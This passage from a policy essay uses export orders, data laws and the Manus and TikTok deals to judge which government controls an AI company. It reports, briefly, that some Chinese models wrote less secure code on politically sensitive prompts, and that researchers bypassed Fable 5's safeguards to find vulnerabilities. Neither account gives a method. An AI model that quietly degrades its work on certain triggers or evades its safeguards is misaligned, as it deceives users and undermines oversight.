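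I find the chairmen more persuasive when they argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts its developers' priorities. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This can happen without anyone ordering it, and the finding does not prove that anyone intended it. Airbnb can test for such behaviour and train it away, but only if it thinks to look for it. Refusals are easy to measure, so removing them does not show how hard it would be to find and remove less obvious faults.

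Beijing has more direct power over the foreigners who use MiniMax's own apps. MiniMax runs those apps itself, so if Beijing ordered it to close them, it could do so the same day.

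## Legal compulsion: which government can give the company orders

Under the compulsion test, a company belongs to the state that can make it act against its own wishes. By this test MiniMax is Chinese despite its foreign customers, because no foreign government could make it keep its apps open if Beijing ordered it to close them. Anthropic uses much the same reasoning when it refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

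The argument for the test has four premises.

1. People ask about a company's nationality mainly because they want to know what it will do when governments want different things.
2. In a serious dispute, a company does what a government can force it to do, whatever its owners and staff would prefer.
3. Governments force companies to act mainly through legal orders, backed by fines, seizures and prison.
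4. For each company, one government can do this more effectively than any other.

If all four claims are true, we can predict which side a company will be on by finding the government with the most power over it. Someone who cares mainly about jobs, as Robert Reich did, will not learn much from this. The easiest claim to dispute is that one government always has the most power, since an international company has something to lose in many countries.

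Legal compulsion is narrower than pressure. If the US government persuades Microsoft to spend less with Mistral, Mistral loses money but can still lawfully serve a Danish agency. If the US government orders Anthropic to stop serving that agency, Anthropic may commit a crime by continuing.

Nearly every government can compel a foreign company to do something. Irish tax inspectors can demand accounts from Anthropic's Dublin office, but that does not make Anthropic Irish. Powers of this kind differ in at least five ways:

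- what officials can order, from filing a form to shutting down the main product;
- whose dealings with the company the order covers;
- how quickly the company must obey;
- whether it may tell anyone;
- whether a judge or anyone else can overrule the officials, and how soon.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities.

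The government seems to have tried persuasion first. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Wilful violations of American export law can carry up to 20 years in prison.

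The order did not treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign, as with deemed exports, but it covered a French bank, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in San Francisco and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

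Checking users' nationality at login would not have been enough to comply with the rule. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a company's internal software may send an employee's request to a model automatically. An American business with foreign staff could therefore have broken the rule without any of those staff opening an Anthropic product.

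A similar order would be even more awkward for Larkfield, the hypothetical developer. Its Canadian founder could not use her own company's best model unless she is a permanent resident. Larkfield's Delaware subsidiary would need a licence to send the model to its parent company, because the parent is registered in the Cayman Islands.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. The list covers more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos again, but Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

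The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, dedicate staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Some of these promises extended its existing work with the government, and it is unclear how much Anthropic would have offered without the order.

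The order also affected companies that received no order themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on 26 June another developer limited the release of its new models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily (S&P Global, 2026).

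### Why lawyers doubted the order

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. BIS has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

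That regulation is an odd basis for restricting citizens of every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for applying the requirement to all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services also suggested that remote access was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

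One of the government's two possible replies was that a competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, so access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it.

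Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and detailed help with a cyberattack might qualify. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But this argument covers only answers that contain such information, so it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. Anthropic said its filters could, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

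Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick in a letter whether he had followed the consultation and public notice requirements for controls on emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and that an "is informed" letter did not require such a review.

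One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

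Legion would have had difficulty challenging the decision as arbitrary or poorly explained, because the US Code's *Title 50* exempts export control decisions from the usual statute that lets courts cancel agency decisions on those grounds. A court can still consider whether officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, and Legion argued that they had. It dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on the question. One of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)).

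The US government may have had more power over Anthropic's foreign customers than over its American ones. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis finds no law that was clear and ready to use for switching the models off for Americans directly. Export law let the government exclude foreigners, and because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, Americans lost access too.

Foreign customers have a reason to worry about better identity checks. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June, Americans would probably have kept access to both models and everyone else would have lost it. The US government could then have kept the order in force for much longer, with fewer complaints from American businesses.

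### How allies and customers reacted

Many European politicians treated the order as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for foreign AI users. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Commission was more careful. A spokesman accepted that the models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory'*).

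Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify (Bloomberg Government, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when they went offline, so the country lost more than commercial access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government asked for an exemption, and that an unnamed person close to Trump, the only source for the reported refusal, said there was "zero chance". The first exemptions went to American organisations, not to allied governments.

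In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. He advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies over time rather than abandon American technology at once.

Christakis objects to the "kill switch" interpretation. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and seemed content when Americans lost access too. He thinks the order discriminated against foreigners because export law works that way, not because officials were trying to hurt Europe.

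He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital in Lyon loses access to the model even if no one in Washington was thinking about France. The compulsion test concerns what a government can do, so the French politicians were asking the right question for that test.

Anthropic later found that Kimi K2.7, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in the Amazon report. The US government could order Anthropic to cut off a French bank's access to its model within hours, but it had no comparable way to stop the bank from using Moonshot's.

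### American orders for data

Besides stopping a company from supplying something, as in the June order, officials can use other laws to make it hand something over. The US *CLOUD Act* (2018), which ended Microsoft's dispute over emails stored in Dublin, covers customer data in the "possession, custody, or control" of communications and computing companies, wherever they store it.

Under the CLOUD Act, US officials generally need a warrant to get the contents of messages, even those stored abroad. Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a judge must find probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel or change an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as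 Britain and Australia do. For other countries, a provider has to rely on older and less certain rules about respect for foreign law.

Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath on 10 June 2025 to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement, according to PPC Land. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that data about French citizens would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, All About Industries reports.

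Carniaux also said that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing reports on government requests in 2013, according to ActuIA. That offers some reassurance about how often American orders reach European customers' data, though Microsoft can publish only what the law lets it disclose. He added that Microsoft challenges requests it considers improper but must still comply with a valid American order.

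Customers can reduce the risk by changing who controls the data. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, shows that the same American legal powers can produce different results depending on how a company designs its cloud. Storing data on servers in France makes little difference if the American cloud company can still retrieve it from Seattle. But the American company may be unable to hand over the data if an independent European company controls all access to it.

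For an AI company, the CLOUD Act would mainly apply to customers' questions and the model's answers, if the company keeps them. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. American officials could therefore use a warrant to obtain a Danish agency's confidential files for a month after the agency sent them, even if no American official was interested in them at the time. The Act would not let officials demand the model's weights, which are not customer records, or order the company to change how the model behaves.

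### American orders to produce

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to fulfil them before other orders. He can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A developer that wilfully refused would risk a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers would risk up to a year in prison.

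The president could plausibly use this law to make Larkfield reserve part of its Texas data centre for the Pentagon, even if other customers had to wait. The law would be much harder to use against a product already on sale. Christakis notes that the law's main power, directing production, does not naturally extend to recalling a model.

It is also doubtful that the government could use the Act to change a developer's terms of sale. The regulations for most orders under the Act let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. A developer could argue that a ban on autonomous weapons is one of its regular terms, and that it does not sell a model without safeguards. Government lawyers could answer that the president's power to allocate facilities does not depend on a company's terms. No court has settled how the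 Act applies to a frontier model.

### Chinese intelligence and data laws

The best-known Chinese power is Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, under which all organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or face criminal charges in serious cases.

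The law does not list the kinds of help that agencies can demand. They could presumably ask Moonshot for a user's conversations, but it is less clear whether they could make the company hide a flaw in a model from foreign customers. The law requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights and lets anyone complain about an agency that exceeds its powers. But an agency does not need a judge's approval before it demands help, and complaints go to other officials.

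Chinese leaders say foreigners misread the law. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. Foreign governments have little way to check this, because the law forbids companies from disclosing the requests they receive.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, although officials are supposed to go through strict approval procedures first. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese government's permission. A Chinese developer that received an American warrant for data in Beijing could therefore be unable to obey both countries' laws.

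The Data Security Law also lets officials review any data handling that may affect national security, and their decisions are final. The government has other ways to stop a deal, as it showed when it ordered Meta and Manus to undo their merger.

| Power | What officials can order | Who must obey | Speed | Secrecy | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Stop supplying a technology without a licence | Companies that supply technology under US export law | Immediate | Private, but Anthropic disclosed it | Courts, on limited grounds |
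| US CLOUD Act warrant | Hand over customers' data | Providers under US jurisdiction | After a judge approves | A judge can forbid disclosure | Judge's approval and later challenges |
| US Defense Production Act | Put defence contracts first | Companies that the US can reach | Days or weeks | Not usually secret | Courts, and limited grounds to reject an order |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Help with intelligence work | Chinese organisations and citizens | No fixed period | The company must keep it secret | Complaints to officials |
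| China's Data Security Law | Hand over data, or withhold it from foreign courts | Organisations that hold the data | After internal approval | Varies | Internal approval; security reviews are final |

### Do Chinese and American powers differ in kind?

Many Americans would object to a table that puts American and Chinese laws side by side. They would say that an American company can refuse an unlawful order and let an independent judge decide, whereas a Chinese company has to do what the Communist Party wants, whatever the statutes say. If they are right, Anthropic and Moonshot might both count as national companies under the compulsion test, but in very different senses.

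Microsoft won its appeal over emails stored in Dublin, and prosecutors had to wait for a new law to obtain them. In June 2026 Anthropic refused an informal request from the US government, then obeyed the formal order. It criticised the order publicly the same evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Bloomberg published the order's wording four days later. A customer sued, and members of both parties questioned the officials responsible. Anthropic is also suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

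There is no well-known case of a Chinese AI developer publicly attacking a national security order on the day it arrived, or defeating one in court. This is weaker evidence that Chinese companies don't resist than it seems, since they may do so in private meetings that nobody reports. But resistance that has to stay private is of little use to foreign customers, because they can't see it or rely on it.

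On the other side of the argument, the United States has given companies orders in secret. In 2007 Yahoo refused an order under a new surveillance law to hand over foreigners' communications. It lost in a secret court, and government lawyers asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day if it did not comply. The public learned about the proposed fine only in 2014. Yahoo got a hearing, but its foreign users did not know about it.

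The June order is the stronger evidence for a customer abroad. Officials acted without publishing their reasons, consulting allies or asking a judge, and Anthropic complied within hours. The order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic negotiated with the officials who had imposed it. For a Danish agency that relied on Fable 5, the experience would have been much the same as being cut off by a Chinese developer on Beijing's orders.

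The two systems differ a good deal in what a company can do after it receives an order, but much less in what officials can do on the first day. The difference is greatest when officials have no legal authority for what they want. Anthropic could refuse their first request and stay in business, at least until they found a law to use. The difference is smaller when officials have a broad statute and are in a hurry, because a three-month court case does not help someone who needs the model this week.

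American courts also can rule only if someone is willing to bring a case. Anthropic had a strong legal argument but chose to negotiate, perhaps because it needed the same officials' goodwill for its next model and was preparing to list its shares. A company may rarely use its right to sue if the government can harm it in many other ways.

### Several governments at once

The main objection to the compulsion test is that several states can usually compel the same company. The US Department of Justice acknowledges this for data, noting that one government may order a provider with customers and offices in many countries to disclose something that another government forbids it to disclose. AI developers have the same problem with their staff, chips and products.

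At least four governments have legal power over Larkfield. The United States can prosecute its executives in San Francisco and restrict its supply of chips. Norway can order the operator of Larkfield's data centre to switch off two thirds of the company's compute. Britain can search the London office, where 350 people work. The European Union can fine the company or take its products off the market, which would threaten much of the 45% of revenue that comes from European customers.

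One reply is that a company's nationality is that of the government with the most power over it. On this view, Larkfield answers to the government of every country where it has an office until their orders conflict, and then it will obey the one that can hurt it most. That is probably the United States, which could imprison the founder, whereas losing Norway would be very expensive.

Britain's dispute with Apple over encryption suggests that a state where a company has many customers can change what the company sells there, but cannot easily change its products for everyone else. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to create a way into encrypted backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple refused and stopped offering that form of encryption to new customers in Britain. The Trump administration objected to the order, and in August the American director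 of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Britain reportedly tried again later, but for British users only. By contrast, when the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the order from its home country applied worldwide.

The reply works less well when different governments control different parts of a company. Suppose Washington orders Larkfield to stop serving foreigners while a copy of its best model is running in Norway. Larkfield's managers in San Francisco would obey. But if Norwegian law allowed it, Norway could order the local operator to keep the machines running for hospitals that rely on them. Norwegian doctors would still be using the model even if Washington punished Larkfield and refused to supply new chips.

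It is also hard to say which government has the most power over a company without knowing what that government wants from it. Norway has more power than Britain over Larkfield's training runs, but Britain has more power over its researchers. ASML is a harder case, because Dutch officials decide whether it gets an export licence, but they restricted its sales to China under American pressure. ASML is Dutch if only legal orders count, but American wishes prevailed on sales to China. Even so, the United States could not have told ASML whom to hire in Eindhoven.

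The test gives the clearest answer for companies like Anthropic, whose executives, headquarters and main suppliers are all within one government's reach. The answer is less certain for Thornmere, the hypothetical developer registered in Singapore and run from London. Britain could arrest the people who run the company, which would probably matter more in an emergency than Singapore's power to dissolve it. If the founders moved to Singapore, Britain would lose most of that advantage, even if every researcher stayed in London.

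## Changing nationality: Manus and TikTok

A company can try to escape a government's power by moving abroad. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025 and cut nearly all its visible ties to China. In 2026, the Chinese government still forced it to undo its sale to the American company Meta. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, stayed in Beijing, and the US government made it hand most of the app's American business to new owners.

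### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in 2022. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and in March 2025 it released Manus, an AI agent that operates a computer itself to carry out tasks such as booking tickets or researching shares. Chinese state media and the Wuhan government praised it as "the next DeepSeek", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. But the agent relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Butterfly Effect had a commercial reason not to look Chinese.

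In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at $500 million, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that the US Treasury raised questions about the investment and that Manus left for Singapore almost immediately. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* dates the move to June, and Caixin dates it to July.

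Manus closed its Chinese offices, dismissed its staff there except for a core team, deleted its Chinese social media account and blocked users with Chinese internet addresses. It already had a company in Singapore, registered in 2023 according to the registration number in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. The move in 2025 therefore changed where people worked more than it changed the firm's legal registration. Manus reportedly had Beijing's approval to leave.

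On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta, which paid about $2 billion. *Manus宣布恢复独立运营* (程, 2026) reports that Xiao was to become a Meta vice president and about 100 employees were to join the Singapore branch of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory. On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. During the inquiry, officials reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving China.

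On 27 April, the Chinese office in charge of reviewing foreign investments prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Meta said that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but it did not fight the order.

### Who owns Manus now

Chinese rules required the parties to restore the situation that existed before the deal. This was difficult because Meta had already integrated Manus into its own operations, as the law firm O'Melveny points out in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Even if Meta returned the shares, its engineers would keep what they had learned from Manus staff. On 11 August Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete the data that some of them had created since the day of the sale.

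Manus's earlier Chinese backers bought it back for $2 billion, according to a person close to the company cited in 财新网's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). The backers were Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. Tencent was to become the largest shareholder, with less than half of the shares, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). The founders took charge again on 1 September.

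Meta seems to have made a poor bargain, because it got back roughly what it had paid for Manus even though the company had grown. Manus's annual recurring revenue had risen from $100 million when Meta bought it to between $400 million and $500 million in June, partly because of support from Meta's advertising system. In October Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led a new investment of more than $500 million, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund (TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026)). According to 张's *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*, that round valued the company at about $4 billion, so the buyers had doubled their money on paper within a few months. These reports do not name Benchmark among the investors.

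The business is also returning to China. In October Manus advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, was setting up a team to make a product for the Chinese market, and was working with Chinese model developers (凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026)).

It is less clear whether Manus's registration is returning to China too. In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July, 钛媒体's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* said instead that it would keep its Singaporean company. In October, *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) named the parent as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. That might be a new Chinese parent, or just the local company that posted the announcement on WeChat.

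On 30 November Xiao registered another company in Beijing, with capital of 1,000 yuan, or about $150 (东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026)). He owns all of it, so it cannot yet be the parent of a business in which Tencent is the largest shareholder. He may, however, be preparing a reorganisation. Manus now has mostly Chinese backers and is hiring in Beijing, but nothing published so far establishes that its ultimate parent is a Chinese company.

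### The American test

The Treasury's outbound investment rules, which limit American investment abroad, apply to Chinese companies that do certain kinds of work in AI, chips or quantum technology. A company counts as Chinese if it meets any of these conditions:

- it is organised under Chinese law, or has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, including Hong Kong and Macau;
- Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board.

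A company outside China can also fall under the rules if it has a stake in a Chinese company that does such work and more than half of its own revenue, profit or spending is attributable to that company.

Most of what Manus did in the summer of 2025 makes sense as an attempt to pass this test. The Internet Governance Project calls it "identity engineering" and thinks the rules covered Manus before it moved. That is plausible but not certain, because an agent built on other companies' models may not count as the kind of AI work the rules cover.

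Manus's ownership was harder to change than its location. Investors in Benchmark's round bought at most 15% of the company ($75 million at a $500 million valuation). If Chinese citizens and companies held 59% of the remaining 85%, they still owned half the shares, so Manus was still Chinese under the second condition, wherever its office was. Selling the whole company to Meta removed that problem.

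The test is also becoming less precise. Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, in December 2025. The Internet Governance Project says the act replaces the fixed thresholds for shares and votes with a standard of "direction or control", which can cover a company whatever percentage Chinese investors own. Proving that nobody in China can direct a company is much harder than calculating whether Chinese shareholders own more than half of it, especially if its founders have families there.

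### Beijing's test

The Chinese decision included no reasons, so lawyers and scholars have had to infer them. Officials used the Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in 2021, though they could have relied on export controls or competition law. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), the decision was the first publicly confirmed use of that review system to undo a cross-border AI deal.

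Article 4 of the measures covers military industries and a second group of sectors that includes important information technology and key technologies. In the second group, investors must report a deal if it gives a foreigner "actual control", as Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* explains. Meta bought the whole company, so it clearly had control. It was less obvious why a Delaware company's purchase of a Singaporean one counted as foreign investment in China.

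Whether a firm can change its nationality seems to depend on where its technology came from. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, a Chinese legal analysis, argues that officials should look at the substance of a deal and ask whether key technology would leave China. On this reading, founders gain nothing by first moving the technology to another company they control abroad, because officials can treat the move and the later sale together.

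Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, thinks Beijing probably wanted to know where the early research took place, who built the product, what data and infrastructure supported it, and who would control the core technology after the sale. She adds that founders and engineers carry much of an AI company's knowledge with them, so in her view Beijing saw the transfer of people as part of the transfer of technology.

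| Fact about Manus in late 2025 | Under the American rules | Under Beijing's apparent approach |
|---|---|---|
| It had its headquarters in Singapore | Helped it count as non-Chinese | Did not take it out of reach |
| It had closed its Chinese offices and blocked Chinese users | Helped to keep its business outside China | Did not change where it had developed its product |
| Its founders were Chinese | Mattered if Chinese holders had half of the shares or votes | Made them carriers of Chinese know-how |
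| Its engineers had built the first version in China | Not a condition | Probably decisive |
| Meta bought all of it | Ended Chinese ownership | Gave a foreigner control |

The last row shows why Manus could not easily have satisfied both governments. Selling to an American company was the surest way to get the US government to stop treating Manus as Chinese, but the sale also prompted the Chinese review.

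### TikTok's new owners

TikTok had partly separated itself from China long before Manus did. It did not operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a sister app, and it had spent years on a plan to keep American users' data in the United States. Congress still passed a law in 2024 that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control of its American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it while officials negotiated a deal.

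The result was TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which took over the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9% because the 2024 law counts an app as foreign-controlled if companies or people based in China, or in one of three other countries, own at least 20% of it. The largest new investors are Oracle, MGX of Abu Dhabi and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, with 15% each. Smaller investors, some with ties to ByteDance's existing shareholders, own the other 35.1%.

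The venture is majority American-owned, as Kam notes, but an Emirati firm has as large a stake as Oracle. The aim was evidently to remove Chinese control, and foreign money from elsewhere was acceptable.

The recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees, was the hardest part to transfer. China had restricted exports of this kind of technology since 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's consent to sell it. Under the settlement, the new venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. The venture controls this American version and decides which content to remove.

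The 2024 act forbids continued cooperation with ByteDance on the operation of the algorithm, and a licence looks like a form of cooperation, but Trump declared that the deal met the law's requirements. ByteDance also kept parts of the American business, including advertising and online shopping, so the new owners control only some of it.

The United States accepted TikTok, a Chinese invention, once most of its owners were American, whereas China objected to American ownership of Manus, another Chinese invention, even though the company had left China. TikTok changed nationality only in the United States, since a user in France still depends on ByteDance.

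### Is Singapore-washing over?

"Singapore-washing" means using Singapore to give a company with Chinese founders a more global identity. It usually involves moving the headquarters there, and sometimes the founders and senior staff. The online fashion company Shein is the best-known earlier example. Founders may have ordinary reasons to move, such as foreign capital, quick visas and less competition than in China, even though the term suggests a trick.

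Some people think the Manus decision has ended the practice. Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that founders had assumed a company in Singapore no longer had to meet China's requirements, and that Manus had shown otherwise. Moonshot AI and two other Chinese AI companies were reportedly considering dismantling their overseas holding structures. The start-up MicoMind distanced itself from American businesses after Beijing's warnings about Manus.

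Chinese regulators have since made such moves harder. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports that new rules make tracing technology to its source a formal part of China's reviews of investments abroad. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), the securities regulator has also tightened its treatment of "red chips", companies that do business in China but list their shares through a foreign parent. Tao's *No more middle ground* (2026) concludes that it is getting harder for technology companies to have it "both ways".

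The other view is that Manus handled its move badly. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that Singapore-washing is supposed to be a deliberate strategy for the whole operation, not a last-minute step. Manus left China in a hurry and sold itself to one of the country's main American competitors in AI less than six months later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anyone in the business should have seen the risk. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, likewise insists that the decision does not forbid AI companies from going abroad.

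The timing supports this second view. Beijing reportedly approved the move to Singapore and acted only after the sale. ByteDance, which has a large operation in Singapore but has never claimed to have left China, operates there without such trouble. A founder can probably still have foreign customers and an office in Singapore.

However, if a start-up with Chinese technology is allowed to move to Singapore but not to sell itself to Meta or Google, venture funds lose some of the most likely buyers for their shares, so American funds will pay less or stay away. The start-up could still list on a stock exchange, perhaps in Hong Kong, but most start-ups never grow large enough. Start-ups may keep relocating to find customers, but relocating may become much less useful for raising American money.

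### Origin and reach

A company can change its registration, managers, owners and customers, but not where its founders wrote the first version of its product. Origin therefore looks like the most permanent test of nationality, and perhaps the most genuine. It is also harsh, because a company that fails it can do nothing to pass it later.

But origin mattered largely because the Chinese government could put pressure on both the sellers and the buyer. Two of Manus's founders were in China and reportedly could not leave. Meta was a foreign company, but Chinese businesses spend billions of dollars a year advertising on its platforms, and Semafor suggests that it did not want to endanger that income. The order would have had little force if the founders and their families had all been abroad and the buyer had earned nothing from China.

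China had a similar hold over the American settlement on TikTok. ByteDance's engineers and code were in Beijing, so China could stop the algorithm from leaving the country. The United States, in turn, could forbid Apple and Google from offering the app to Americans. Neither government could get everything it wanted without the other's cooperation, so ByteDance kept a stake and a licence.

DeepMind began in Britain and still has a large laboratory there, but Britain never tried to take it back from Google. Britain lacked a suitable law at the time of the sale and seems not to have wanted to stop it. A company's origin becomes important when the government there has part of the company within its reach, the legal means to act and a reason to do so.

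A company's technology can also lose its connection to the country where it was first developed. Software companies constantly rewrite their products, so a start-up that spent ten years in Singapore with local engineers might keep almost none of its original technology. Beijing could still say that the company began in China, but it would be hard to argue that a buyer was acquiring Chinese research. Manus had been abroad for less than six months when it agreed to the sale. In September 2026 it released a second version, built on a new framework of its own, and by October it was looking for engineers in Beijing to work on what comes next.

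## Declared allegiance: companies that choose a side

Governments forced ByteDance to give up most of TikTok's American business and Meta to give up Manus. Other AI companies choose to say which country they support. A company's allegiance is its stated and practised preference for one state's interests over another's, and it shows in what the company does when the law leaves it a choice. Allegiance differs from obedience to the law, because a company can follow every US government order without caring whether the United States or China comes out ahead.

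### Why costly acts are better evidence

A statement of loyalty is weak evidence because a company with no loyalty has good reasons to make one too. Governments award contracts and export licences, and they decide whether to break up large companies. Facebook's patriotic talking points of 2018 were a response to the threat of a breakup.

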